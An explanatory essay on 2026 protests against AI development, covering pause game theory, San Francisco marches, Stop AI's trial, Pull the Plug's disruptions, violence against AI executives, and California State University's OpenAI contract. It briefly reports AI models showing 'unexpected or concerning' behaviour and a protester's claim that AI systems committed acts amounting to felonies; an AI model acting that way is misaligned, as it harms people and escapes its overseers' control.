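Both companies do best if both pause. But a company that pauses while the other races gets nothing, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the other to pause. Let *p* be the probability that the other company pauses. Pausing then has an expected value of 4*p*, and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be above 2/3.

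Suppose Amodei thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would pause. Anthropic's expected payoff would be 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though it would prefer that both companies paused. If a public promise from Sam Altman raised Amodei's estimate to 80%, the expected payoff would be 3.2 from pausing and 2.8 from racing, so Anthropic would pause. Promises can change what companies do in this game because each company prefers to pause if it expects the other to.

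A pause is harder to trust when more companies are involved. Suppose there are five, and any one of them can ruin the pause for the rest by racing. A company that is 90% sure of each of the other four, independently, should put the chance that all four pause at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under the 2/3 threshold, so the company still races.

The result also depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. If it gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, its expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* it expects from pausing, whatever the value of *p*. The company would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause. Its rival would do the same, so each would get 2 when both could have had 4, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve this, because a company gains 1 by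 breaking its word while the other keeps its own, unless the damage to its reputation outweighs that gain.

A penalty could solve this problem if someone can detect cheating. Suppose an agency fines a company 4 for racing alone and catches half of those that do. The expected fine is 2, which reduces the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and brings back the first game, where enough trust leads to a pause. If the agency catches only one cheat in ten, the expected fine is 0.4 and racing alone still has the higher payoff. A law could also penalise companies when both race. With the same expected fine of 2, the average payoff would be 3*p* for racing and 4*p* for pausing, so a company would do better to pause even if it had very little trust in its rival.

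Verification also protects a company that keeps its promise. In the first game, a company that pauses gets 0 if the other cheats. If it found out early enough to resume training and end up with 1.5, it would need to believe there was only a 1/3 chance of the other pausing, instead of 2/3, to justify pausing itself. A conditional pause has this advantage only if the company finds out quickly, which no existing system can ensure.

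The word "credibly" in the campaign's demand covers all of this. Stop the AI Race asks companies for the promise first, and Trazzi hopes that once enough leaders have made it, they can agree on a pause and how to enforce it. Their responses would still be informative. A chief executive who refused would be suggesting either that he wants to race even if everybody else stops or that he does not believe anyone could check, and governments would want to know which. But a company gives up almost nothing by making the promise while it expects the others to keep racing, and it can withdraw the promise later. Anthropic had removed an earlier commitment from its own policy only weeks before the first march.

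### What the company heads said

Hassabis has come closest to making the promise. In an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026), he answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. Stop the AI Race fairly describes him as open to a conditional pause, but PauseAI overstated his answer when it said before the February march that he had already agreed in principle. The interview was long and covered many other subjects, and he did not set out conditions or commit Google, which owns DeepMind and could overrule him.

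Hassabis's answer does not show that the hunger strike changed his mind, although he gave it four months after the strike and on the same point. He had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought a pause would need the whole world, including China, to take part and someone to monitor it. A pause on those terms is roughly what Trazzi asked him to support. Hassabis had also objected that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium, so many more people could build dangerous systems when it ended. His conditional promise does not address that objection, and a treaty would do so only if it also limited hardware.

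The other replies were vaguer. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Other companies are also in the race, so he was explaining why he thought a pause would be difficult. The campaign also points to OpenAI's charter, which it says commits the company to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. But that commitment would still let the leading laboratory continue. In July, Financial Express reported that the companies had still not directly answered the campaign's demand. The Anthropic Institute has said it "expects" Anthropic would pause under the right conditions, but Trazzi argues that an expectation is not a commitment.

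The most common objection to any pause is that if American companies stop, Chinese ones can overtake them. Stop the AI Race answers that it has never asked for a pause by American companies alone. Its demand covers every major company in the world, and Trazzi's letter to Hassabis named China. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who marched in November, used the objection to argue for a treaty. In Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek version of an AFP report, he reasoned that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States does, China takes it.

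This answers the charge that the protesters want to disarm unilaterally. It does not show that China would agree, or that anyone could verify its compliance. A commentary from the National University of Singapore argues that verifying an AI treaty would be about as hard as verifying a nuclear one. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies as well as governments without exposing secrets, and their opponents would have ample resources to hide their work. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop and still has gaps. The commentary adds that competition between the two countries makes joint compliance "strategically irrational for either party".

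According to the commentary, each government believes it would get 5 in the game for racing alone. The protesters believe the winner of a race to superintelligence would probably lose control of it and die with everyone else, which would make racing alone worth far less. The game doesn't establish which belief is right. But a government that expected to lose control would have less reason to cheat, so persuading the two governments of the danger could matter as much as designing the inspections.

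### From companies to governments

Stop the AI Race had always hoped that an international agreement would eventually enforce the pause. In autumn 2026 it began directing its main demands at governments. On 12 September Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had also argued for government intervention. Trazzi complained that Washington had not answered them, and organised what he called a rapid-response march for Thursday 17 September.

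The march began at OpenAI at 9 a.m., stopped at Anthropic and ended at City Hall. The protesters wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that they also wanted a global treaty to limit what advanced AI can do, and urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. Reichstadter told KTVU (*Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on*, 2026) that AI systems had done things that would amount to 17 felonies if people had done them, and that nobody had been arrested.

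The local demand fits badly with the campaign's original one. If San Francisco had the power to stop OpenAI and Anthropic, and used it, Google, Meta and Chinese developers would continue their work. The conditional promise was supposed to prevent this outcome, in which the companies that pause gain nothing. The companies could also move the work elsewhere. An emergency declaration would have made more sense as a way to draw attention and embarrass the federal government than as a way to control AI.

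Africanews reported only "dozens" of marchers, although the dangers of AI were leading the news that week. OpenAI had just disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Two days before the march, Barmann's local news round-up, *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026), listed it first.

The timing must explain some of the low turnout. Most people have work or classes on a Thursday morning, and the earlier marches had taken place on Saturday afternoons. But the organisers had reason to choose that Thursday, when AI company employees would be at work and City Hall would be open. It was also the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference next to Anthropic's offices that drew about 43,000 people to the city and included Altman and Amodei among its speakers. Because the march responded to Amodei's call, supporters had at most five days' notice, and the organisers did not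 have months to build a coalition, as they had before the July march.

The news may have reduced turnout, because some people who would have marched to make executives admit the danger felt less need to once the executives were asking for a slowdown themselves. Max Blair, one of the organisers, took the opposite view. In KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), he welcomed the moves by politicians and company heads but said that they needed "a groundswell of public support". Nobody surveyed the people who stayed at home, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

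The next march was on Saturday 14 November, when about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI and marched behind a band. Stop the AI Race organised this one too, its fourth since March, alongside rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, according to an AFP report that La Nación carried in Spanish as *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The marchers now wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI had published a draft treaty in May, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, put the Paris turnout at about 100 and said that companies could not be trusted to guarantee people's safety.

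Turnout was higher than in September after the return to a Saturday, which supports the explanation about working hours. But the crowd in San Francisco, where many of the AI companies are based, was still smaller than the lowest count for July, despite more notice, a summit to target, and months of alarming news about AI. Rallies in other cities may have drawn some people away (Soares, for example, was in Washington), and the total across all cities would better measure the movement than San Francisco alone.

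## Stop AI, Pull the Plug and the use of disruption

For a year before his hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter had been breaking the law to oppose AI. He met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

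Unlike PauseAI's leaders, who fear losing the public's support, Reichstadter thinks a smaller group could be enough. "This is not necessarily about reaching everybody," he told Morgan (2026). He was looking for people "who are willing to push back". Stop AI has remained very small. About 20 people came to each of two press conferences it held in 2026.

Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. This is broader than the *Statement on Superintelligence* or ControlAI's bill, since it would also stop companies from building an AI that only matched human abilities. Someone who expects such a system to kill everyone within a few years would understandably find letters to politicians too slow. But groups with drastic demands do not always use drastic tactics. PauseAI stays within the law, even though the pause it wants could turn out to be permanent,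 while Pull the Plug disrupts events to ask for a citizens' assembly.

### Blockades and arrests

Stop AI dates its first blockades to the autumn of 2024, when Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI office and, on two later days, the entrance to another. The blockade that led to a trial took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cut the chain and issued citations.

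One of those who refused was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley who had already spent short periods in jail for other protests, including some over nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged her, Kirchner and Reichstadter with misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime in the United States. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Police booked him into jail in early December 2025 for allegedly returning, and the court postponed the trial, according to Particle's *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November and disappeared. Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026, and Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to face a jury in San Francisco.

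The defendants wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a witness. In November 2025 a member of their defence team walked on stage during a public talk and served him with a subpoena, which made national news. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

### The necessity defence

Since its first arrests, Stop AI had planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking a law to prevent a more serious harm. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a snowstorm. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes one protester as claiming "the right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives".

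Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant must prove that:

- she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she actually believed the act was necessary;
- a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

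She only has to show that each of these is more likely than not, a lower standard than the prosecution has to meet to prove the crime.

Kaufmyn's sincerity was probably the easiest part to prove. The emergency was harder to prove, because nobody had built superintelligence in February 2025 and experts disagreed about when, or whether, anyone would. She also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the nearby pavement. Protesters can answer that three years of lawful appeals have not stopped the companies, but American courts generally treat lobbying and voting as adequate alternatives even when they fail. Chaining one office door on a Saturday was also unlikely to prevent human extinction, since OpenAI trains its models in data centres elsewhere.

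A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1991. The defendants in *United States v. Schoon* had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court held that necessity cannot excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law they do not object to in order to protest something else. The decision did not bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn, but her protest was also indirect, because she did not object to trespass laws.

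Juries have occasionally been more sympathetic. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists over damage to the chimney of a coal power station, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. The activists relied on an English rule that lets people damage property to protect other property, so the case is only a partial parallel. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, also called an eminent scientist, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who testified about how difficult it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe.

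Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported on 10 June that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her press release did not mention necessity, but David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected that defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. If so, the judge must have allowed jurors to consider it, which many judges refuse to do in protest cases. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether they doubted the danger from AI or only that blocking a door was necessary to prevent it.

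Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed one of the convictions, for business interference, "because of first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional right to free speech, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get 30 days.

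She began her sentence on 14 August 2026. Supporters called it the first imprisonment over a protest against AI. Reichstadter had been jailed before her, but for an alleged breach of a court order rather than to serve a sentence.

An acquittal would not have made blockades legal, because one jury's verdict does not bind other courts. Kaufmyn wanted the trial mainly to publicise her warning, but at first it drew little coverage. Only Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, had answered the group's press release when the trial opened. Her jail term drew international coverage, but news about dangerous AI agents had already given editors a reason to be interested that month. Krueger suggested that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", but Stop AI lacks the kind of base that Parks had. Parks's arrest in 1955 set off a bus boycott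 by tens of thousands of people, many of whom belonged to churches and civil rights groups that could organise it.

The group is now shifting its attention from the companies to San Francisco's elected supervisors. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn said. She hopes to start with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who once came to her divorce party. Others have taken direct action. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours on 10 August 2026 before being removed.

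### Pull the Plug's interruptions

Pull the Plug, Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken's group, launched publicly in January 2026 and brought methods from the climate movement to British protests against AI. Most of its members are between 20 and 40, and some came from Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads to demand an end to new oil and gas projects.

In September one member interrupted an AI event in London run by the design software company Canva. She stood up during a panel of investors called "Why London, Why Now?" and spoke until security removed her. She said that people were frightened by a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and by 500 data centres that were driving two-thirds of the country into drought. She also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone in the room had voted on any of this. Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi*, a Serbian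 report, adds that she called for a moratorium on new data centres, and cautions that the 10% figure was her claim, not an established fact. The drought figure was also her claim, and she offered no evidence for it.

Around the start of October, four members went to a hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" until staff wrestled them out. Formosa Deportiva describes the protest as a small gesture.

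Neither interruption can have hindered the industry much. A blockade keeps people out of their offices for a while, but a panel can resume minutes after a heckler leaves. Pull the Plug mainly wanted the videos. The speech at the Canva event received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post reported on it. Emma, who had never taken direct action before, said she wanted to show people "that they don't have to feel powerless". Likes are a poor guide to how many viewers agreed or took action.

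Disruption can also give people the wrong idea of what a group wants. In *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, the Croatian education site srednja.hr described Pull the Plug as fighting for a ban on AI. Pull The Plug's *About Us* states, "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". The group also threatens to set up a citizens' assembly itself if ministers refuse to fund one, but a shouted slogan about pulling the plug conveys little of this.

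The range of complaints adds to the confusion. Emma joined because she feared a catastrophe, and the speaker at the Canva event began by talking about extinction. But Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, which advertised a national march for 5 December 2026, listed surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction.

The group raises money from members and foundations, but it also relies on an anonymous donor from the AI industry, which is a further weakness. Opponents could accuse it of astroturfing, or of attacking one company to benefit another. There is no evidence of either, but the group could answer such an accusation more easily if it named the donor.

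### Threats and violence

Stop AI, Pull the Plug and PauseAI all reject violence, but a few people whose actions have been linked to anger at AI have made threats or, prosecutors allege, tried to kill.

Stop AI's own crisis began with an argument about its message. In autumn 2025 its members elected Matthew Hall as leader, and he wanted to talk less exclusively about extinction because "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently thought the group was becoming too mild. During the dispute he allegedly assaulted Hall and reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. On 21 November, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told employees to shelter in place. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began, and at her press conference she appealed to him to get in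 touch.

Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025, but Reichstadter says he left in August amid internal disputes. He still spoke at that press conference, so the separation may be less complete than the group suggests.

The gravest incident took place on Friday 10 April 2026. Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police said he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*).

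California prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. He faces 19 years to life in prison on those charges. Federal prosecutors charged him separately with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in the state case. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and obtained a mental health evaluation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

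Moreno-Gama used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, but both groups say he was never a member. He joined PauseAI's public server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. These accounts come from the groups, which had good reason to distance themselves from him, but they include details that a group trying to hide a connection would probably have left out.

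Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke, and had to spend much of the trip answering questions about the suspect. She complained that opponents were smearing PauseAI by association. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, argued that peaceful organising matters more after an attack because it can "give people something other than violence to do".

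Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has criticised both groups for years, holds their message partly responsible. She argues that young, anxious people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent can draw violent conclusions without anyone telling them to, though she does not accuse Elmore of advocating violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can push some of them towards violence, as he says happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 19th century.

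Moreno-Gama's case cannot settle this disagreement. Stop AI's warning may have led him to leave the forum but not to give up on violence, or he may never have been interested in its peaceful campaign. His lawyer says he had publicly argued for peaceful measures, and his parents say his mental health problems were recent. Campaigners can still act on Weiss-Blatt's concern. If they believe extinction is a real danger, they can't reasonably stop saying so, but they can avoid implying that everyone's fate depends on what one reader does next.

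Other incidents have no documented tie to these campaigns. Also in April 2026, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre. In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company. Formosa Deportiva also reports that anarchist or far-left groups claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany over the previous year. Lubrano expects anger at AI to become a more prominent cause of political violence.

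### Does disruption help or harm a cause?

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how people react to disruptive protest for causes unrelated to AI. Participants saw accounts of movements, such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, that used either mild tactics or more extreme ones such as blocking a highway or vandalism. They supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its cause, largely regardless of their politics. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral and to identify less with the protesters. The dilemma is that such tactics can still attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

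Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then studied how disruption affects support for moderates in the same movement. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), they described two factions to 2,772 people across two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The moderate faction was always the same, but the other faction's aims and tactics varied. People supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not produce this effect.

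These findings are compatible because they concern different groups. Someone who reads about a Stop AI blockade might think worse of Stop AI and better of PauseAI. But if the blockade also makes that reader care less about stopping AI, PauseAI could become more popular even as support for its goal falls.

For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a difference of fewer than 40 people in the sample. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests,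 and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time, so the protests may not have caused all of the change.

Climate campaigners disagree about how well disruption worked. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Extinction Rebellion and similar groups with much of the recent government action on climate change. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, days after Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of central London, but school strikes and new scientific reports were also putting pressure on politicians. Rupert Read, once a prominent figure in Extinction Rebellion, told Prospect that by 2020 it had become "quite clear" that the group "wasn't working". He now wants a "moderate flank" for people who support the cause but dislike the tactics.

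The climate results may not apply to AI. Friends of the Earth had existed for half a century by 2022, and half the sample already supported it. Few people know PauseAI, and its name is easily confused with Stop AI's. Disruption can make moderates look better only if people can tell them apart from disruptive activists, and the attack on Altman's home led reporters to question both groups together. Views on AI may also be less settled than views on climate change, so a first impression, good or bad, could matter more.

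The targets also differ. Just Stop Oil held up drivers who had no say over oil licences, whereas Pull the Plug interrupts investors and executives at their own events. Pull the Plug's approach may cause less resentment but also attract less attention. The essay on civil disobedience accepts that copying a method from one movement to another without regard to context "just doesn't work".

PauseAI's recruitment figures are also inconclusive. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Kaufmyn's jail term and the interruption at Canva's event fell in the same two months. The jumps followed news about AI itself, which suggests disruption played little part in them.

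## Student protest against AI at universities in 2026

Most of the students who protested against AI on American campuses in 2026 wanted their own universities to stop buying AI products or using them on students, rather than to stop OpenAI or Google from building more capable models. Universities are more exposed to protest than AI companies because their managers work alongside the people who object, and public universities have to release many contracts and planning documents on request.

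### The OpenAI contract at California State University

The largest dispute is at California State University (CSU), a public system of 22 campuses with about 460,000 students. In January 2025, CSU signed an 18-month contract with OpenAI, worth almost $17 million, without inviting bids from other companies. It bought ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot that has higher usage limits and by default does not train new models on users' conversations. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes a December 2024 planning document in which university leaders called a partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, says CSU chose OpenAI as the most cost-effective option.

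Most students and staff learned of the contract from an announcement in February 2025. Katie Karroum, a vice-president of the Cal State Student Association, complained in CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) that the university had neither consulted nor warned her organisation. Clark replied that CSU had followed the recommendations of an advisory committee on generative AI that included students and faculty. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney of San Francisco State University wrote in the American Association of University Professors' *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education* that the committee included two professors and one student at the time.

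The contract coincided with job cuts. Sonoma State announced layoffs and programme closures in January 2025, and San Francisco State later proposed to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track academics. The whole system faced a $144 million budget cut in 2025–26. Lincoln and Kenney started a petition asking CSU to let the contract lapse and spend the savings on jobs. The renewed contract costs $13 million a year, or 9% of that cut, so cancelling it would not have balanced the budget. But if an academic costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits (an illustrative figure), $13 million would fund about 87 positions, more than San Francisco State proposed to cut.

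By March 2026 the petition had more than 3,000 signatures, over 1,600 of them from CSU faculty, students and alumni, according to organisers' data reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). More than 250 of those 1,600 signed in the two days after OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense became public. Clark said the petition did not reflect the community's overall sentiment. The signatories were a tiny fraction of CSU's students and staff, though many people who dislike a contract don't sign petitions against it.

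In April 2025 the California Faculty Association, the academics' union, filed a charge with the state's Public Employment Relations Board, arguing that CSU had to negotiate over the effects of its AI programme on jobs and workload. The board issued a complaint against CSU in January 2026. Lincoln and Kenney describe this as upholding the union's charge, but a complaint only allows the case to proceed. Settlement talks failed in March, which left the decision to an administrative law judge. In June the union was also still pressing for a clause in its next contract to stop AI from replacing its members, as Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*.

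Students did not all want the same outcome. Students for Quality Education, an activist group, wanted the contract to end. In the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026), Karroum asks for a formal role in future decisions, clear rules on AI in coursework, and a public account of the system's energy and water use, but does not ask CSU to cancel the contract. One of her main complaints is that some professors encourage AI while others punish any suspected use, sometimes accusing dozens of students at once based on unreliable detection software.

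### The protests in April and October

On 22 April more than a dozen students at San José State held a noisy demonstration outside the library, where the university and the city had opened an "AI Center for Civic and Social Good" in March. Some of them went inside and covered the centre's sign with a banner reading "AI Center for War and Genocide". Staff removed the banner about half an hour later. Fight Back! News' *San Jose students disrupt so-called “AI Center for Civic and Social Good”*, a sympathetic account by an activist outlet, names Students for a Democratic Society as the organiser. The group objected to the centre's backing from Nvidia, Alphabet and OpenAI because those companies do military work. It had campaigned for two years against the university's ties to arms suppliers, and it was not asking CSU to cancel ChatGPT Edu.

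Students for Quality Education protested the contract at Chico State the next day. The Orion's *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State* (2026) reports that students with a megaphone shouted "you can still cheat for free" at people passing by. They objected to the cost, the environmental damage and the causes that OpenAI's money supports. A first-year nursing student worried about classmates who relied on AI to get through basic anatomy. University Times, the student paper at Cal State Los Angeles, called the opponents "small but loud" and reported protests on 11 campuses in late April.

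CSU renewed the contract a month later, for $13 million a year over three years. In the same week, its chief financial officer promised more training and "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance" on AI use, according to EdSource (2026). Karroum had asked for such guidance in February, so her association may have won something that the protesters had not. But CSU had other reasons to act. Only 0.7% of students had completed its voluntary training by April, and a state legislator, Mike Fong, had introduced a bill that would require CSU to provide training on any AI product its campuses use. Torres (2026) found in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that students at Cal Poly Pomona still faced different rules from one course to the next in September.

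On 20 October, the day of a national student walkout over AI, a few dozen students at San Diego State marched to the student union and called on the California State University system to end its contract with OpenAI. Their signs mentioned job losses, an OpenAI co-founder's financial support for Donald Trump, data centres, and the use of AI by immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Claudia Gonzalez, an intern with Students for Quality Education, told KPBS that many students no longer know how to write a paragraph or a basic email (*SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). A university spokesperson responded that higher education "cannot ignore this shift" and that graduates increasingly need to be fluent in AI.

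The students were five months too late for the renewal, but they could still affect the contract. According to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, CSU can cancel each year if it gives notice, so campaigners have an annual deadline to organise around.

### What CSU pays for and who uses it

Higher Ed Dive reports that more than 460,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff are eligible for ChatGPT Edu. At $13 million a year, CSU pays about $25 per eligible person. About 47% had activated an account by September, according to Torres, so CSU pays about $53 a year per activated account. Some of those people may not use it regularly.

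CSU argues that its ChatGPT licences are cheap. From July 2025 to June 2026 it paid $15 million for up to 500,000 users, or $30 per licence. The renewal covers up to 675,000 users, including recent graduates, at about $19 per licence. The University of Southern California pays $3.1 million a year for 80,000 people, or nearly $39 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026).

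A later deal makes CSU's price look less impressive. In November 2026 the University of California, a separate public system with roughly 300,000 students, bought ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Some faculty called the deal "unwise". The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports a price equivalent to no more than $4 per student a year. The two contracts may include different services, but a gap that large supports the complaint that CSU should have invited bids. The purchase also suggests that the protests at CSU did little to deter the University of California.

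The university's best argument is fairness. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, told NPR that without a shared subscription, wealthier students would have better tools. Sejal Daterao, a master's student at Long Beach who uses ChatGPT Edu to summarise lectures and write practice quizzes, said she would struggle to pay for a premium account. Lincoln and Kenney underrate this benefit when they claim the Edu version differs from the free one only in how it handles data.

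But a subscription cannot make access fairer for students who don't use it. In autumn 2025, only about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT said they used CSU's version. They had received accounts a few months earlier, so habit may partly explain the low use. Karroum reports that some students also stay with the free version because they fear CSU could monitor them on the university's version.

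ChatGPT's safety is also disputed. Lincoln told EdSource that it is "suspected to be very dangerous to a percent of its users", referring to lawsuits that connect it with suicide and psychological harm. Lincoln also said that CSU implies the product is safe by handing it out. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at Cal Poly's Maritime Academy, replied that false answers and risks to mental health are exactly why academics should help shape the technology. Most students would use ChatGPT even without the contract, which weakens Lincoln's argument a little, but CSU is still responsible for what it recommends.

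### The 2025 survey

Both sides cite a survey that researchers at San Diego State ran across the system in autumn 2025. They invited more than 470,000 students and 61,000 faculty and staff, according to eCampus News (2026). California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports 94,060 respondents: 80,626 students, 6,085 faculty and 7,349 other staff. The table combines that report's figures with NPR's.

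| | Students | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 53% | 59% |
| Doubt that AI benefits education overall | 65% | 59% |
| Report a positive effect on their learning or work | 64% | 56% |
| Report a negative effect | 35% | 52% |
| Worry about job security | 82% | 78% |
| Worry about human creativity | 83% | 82% |
| Worry about the environment | 80% | 84% |

The researchers asked the faculty about positive and negative effects separately, and more than half reported each.

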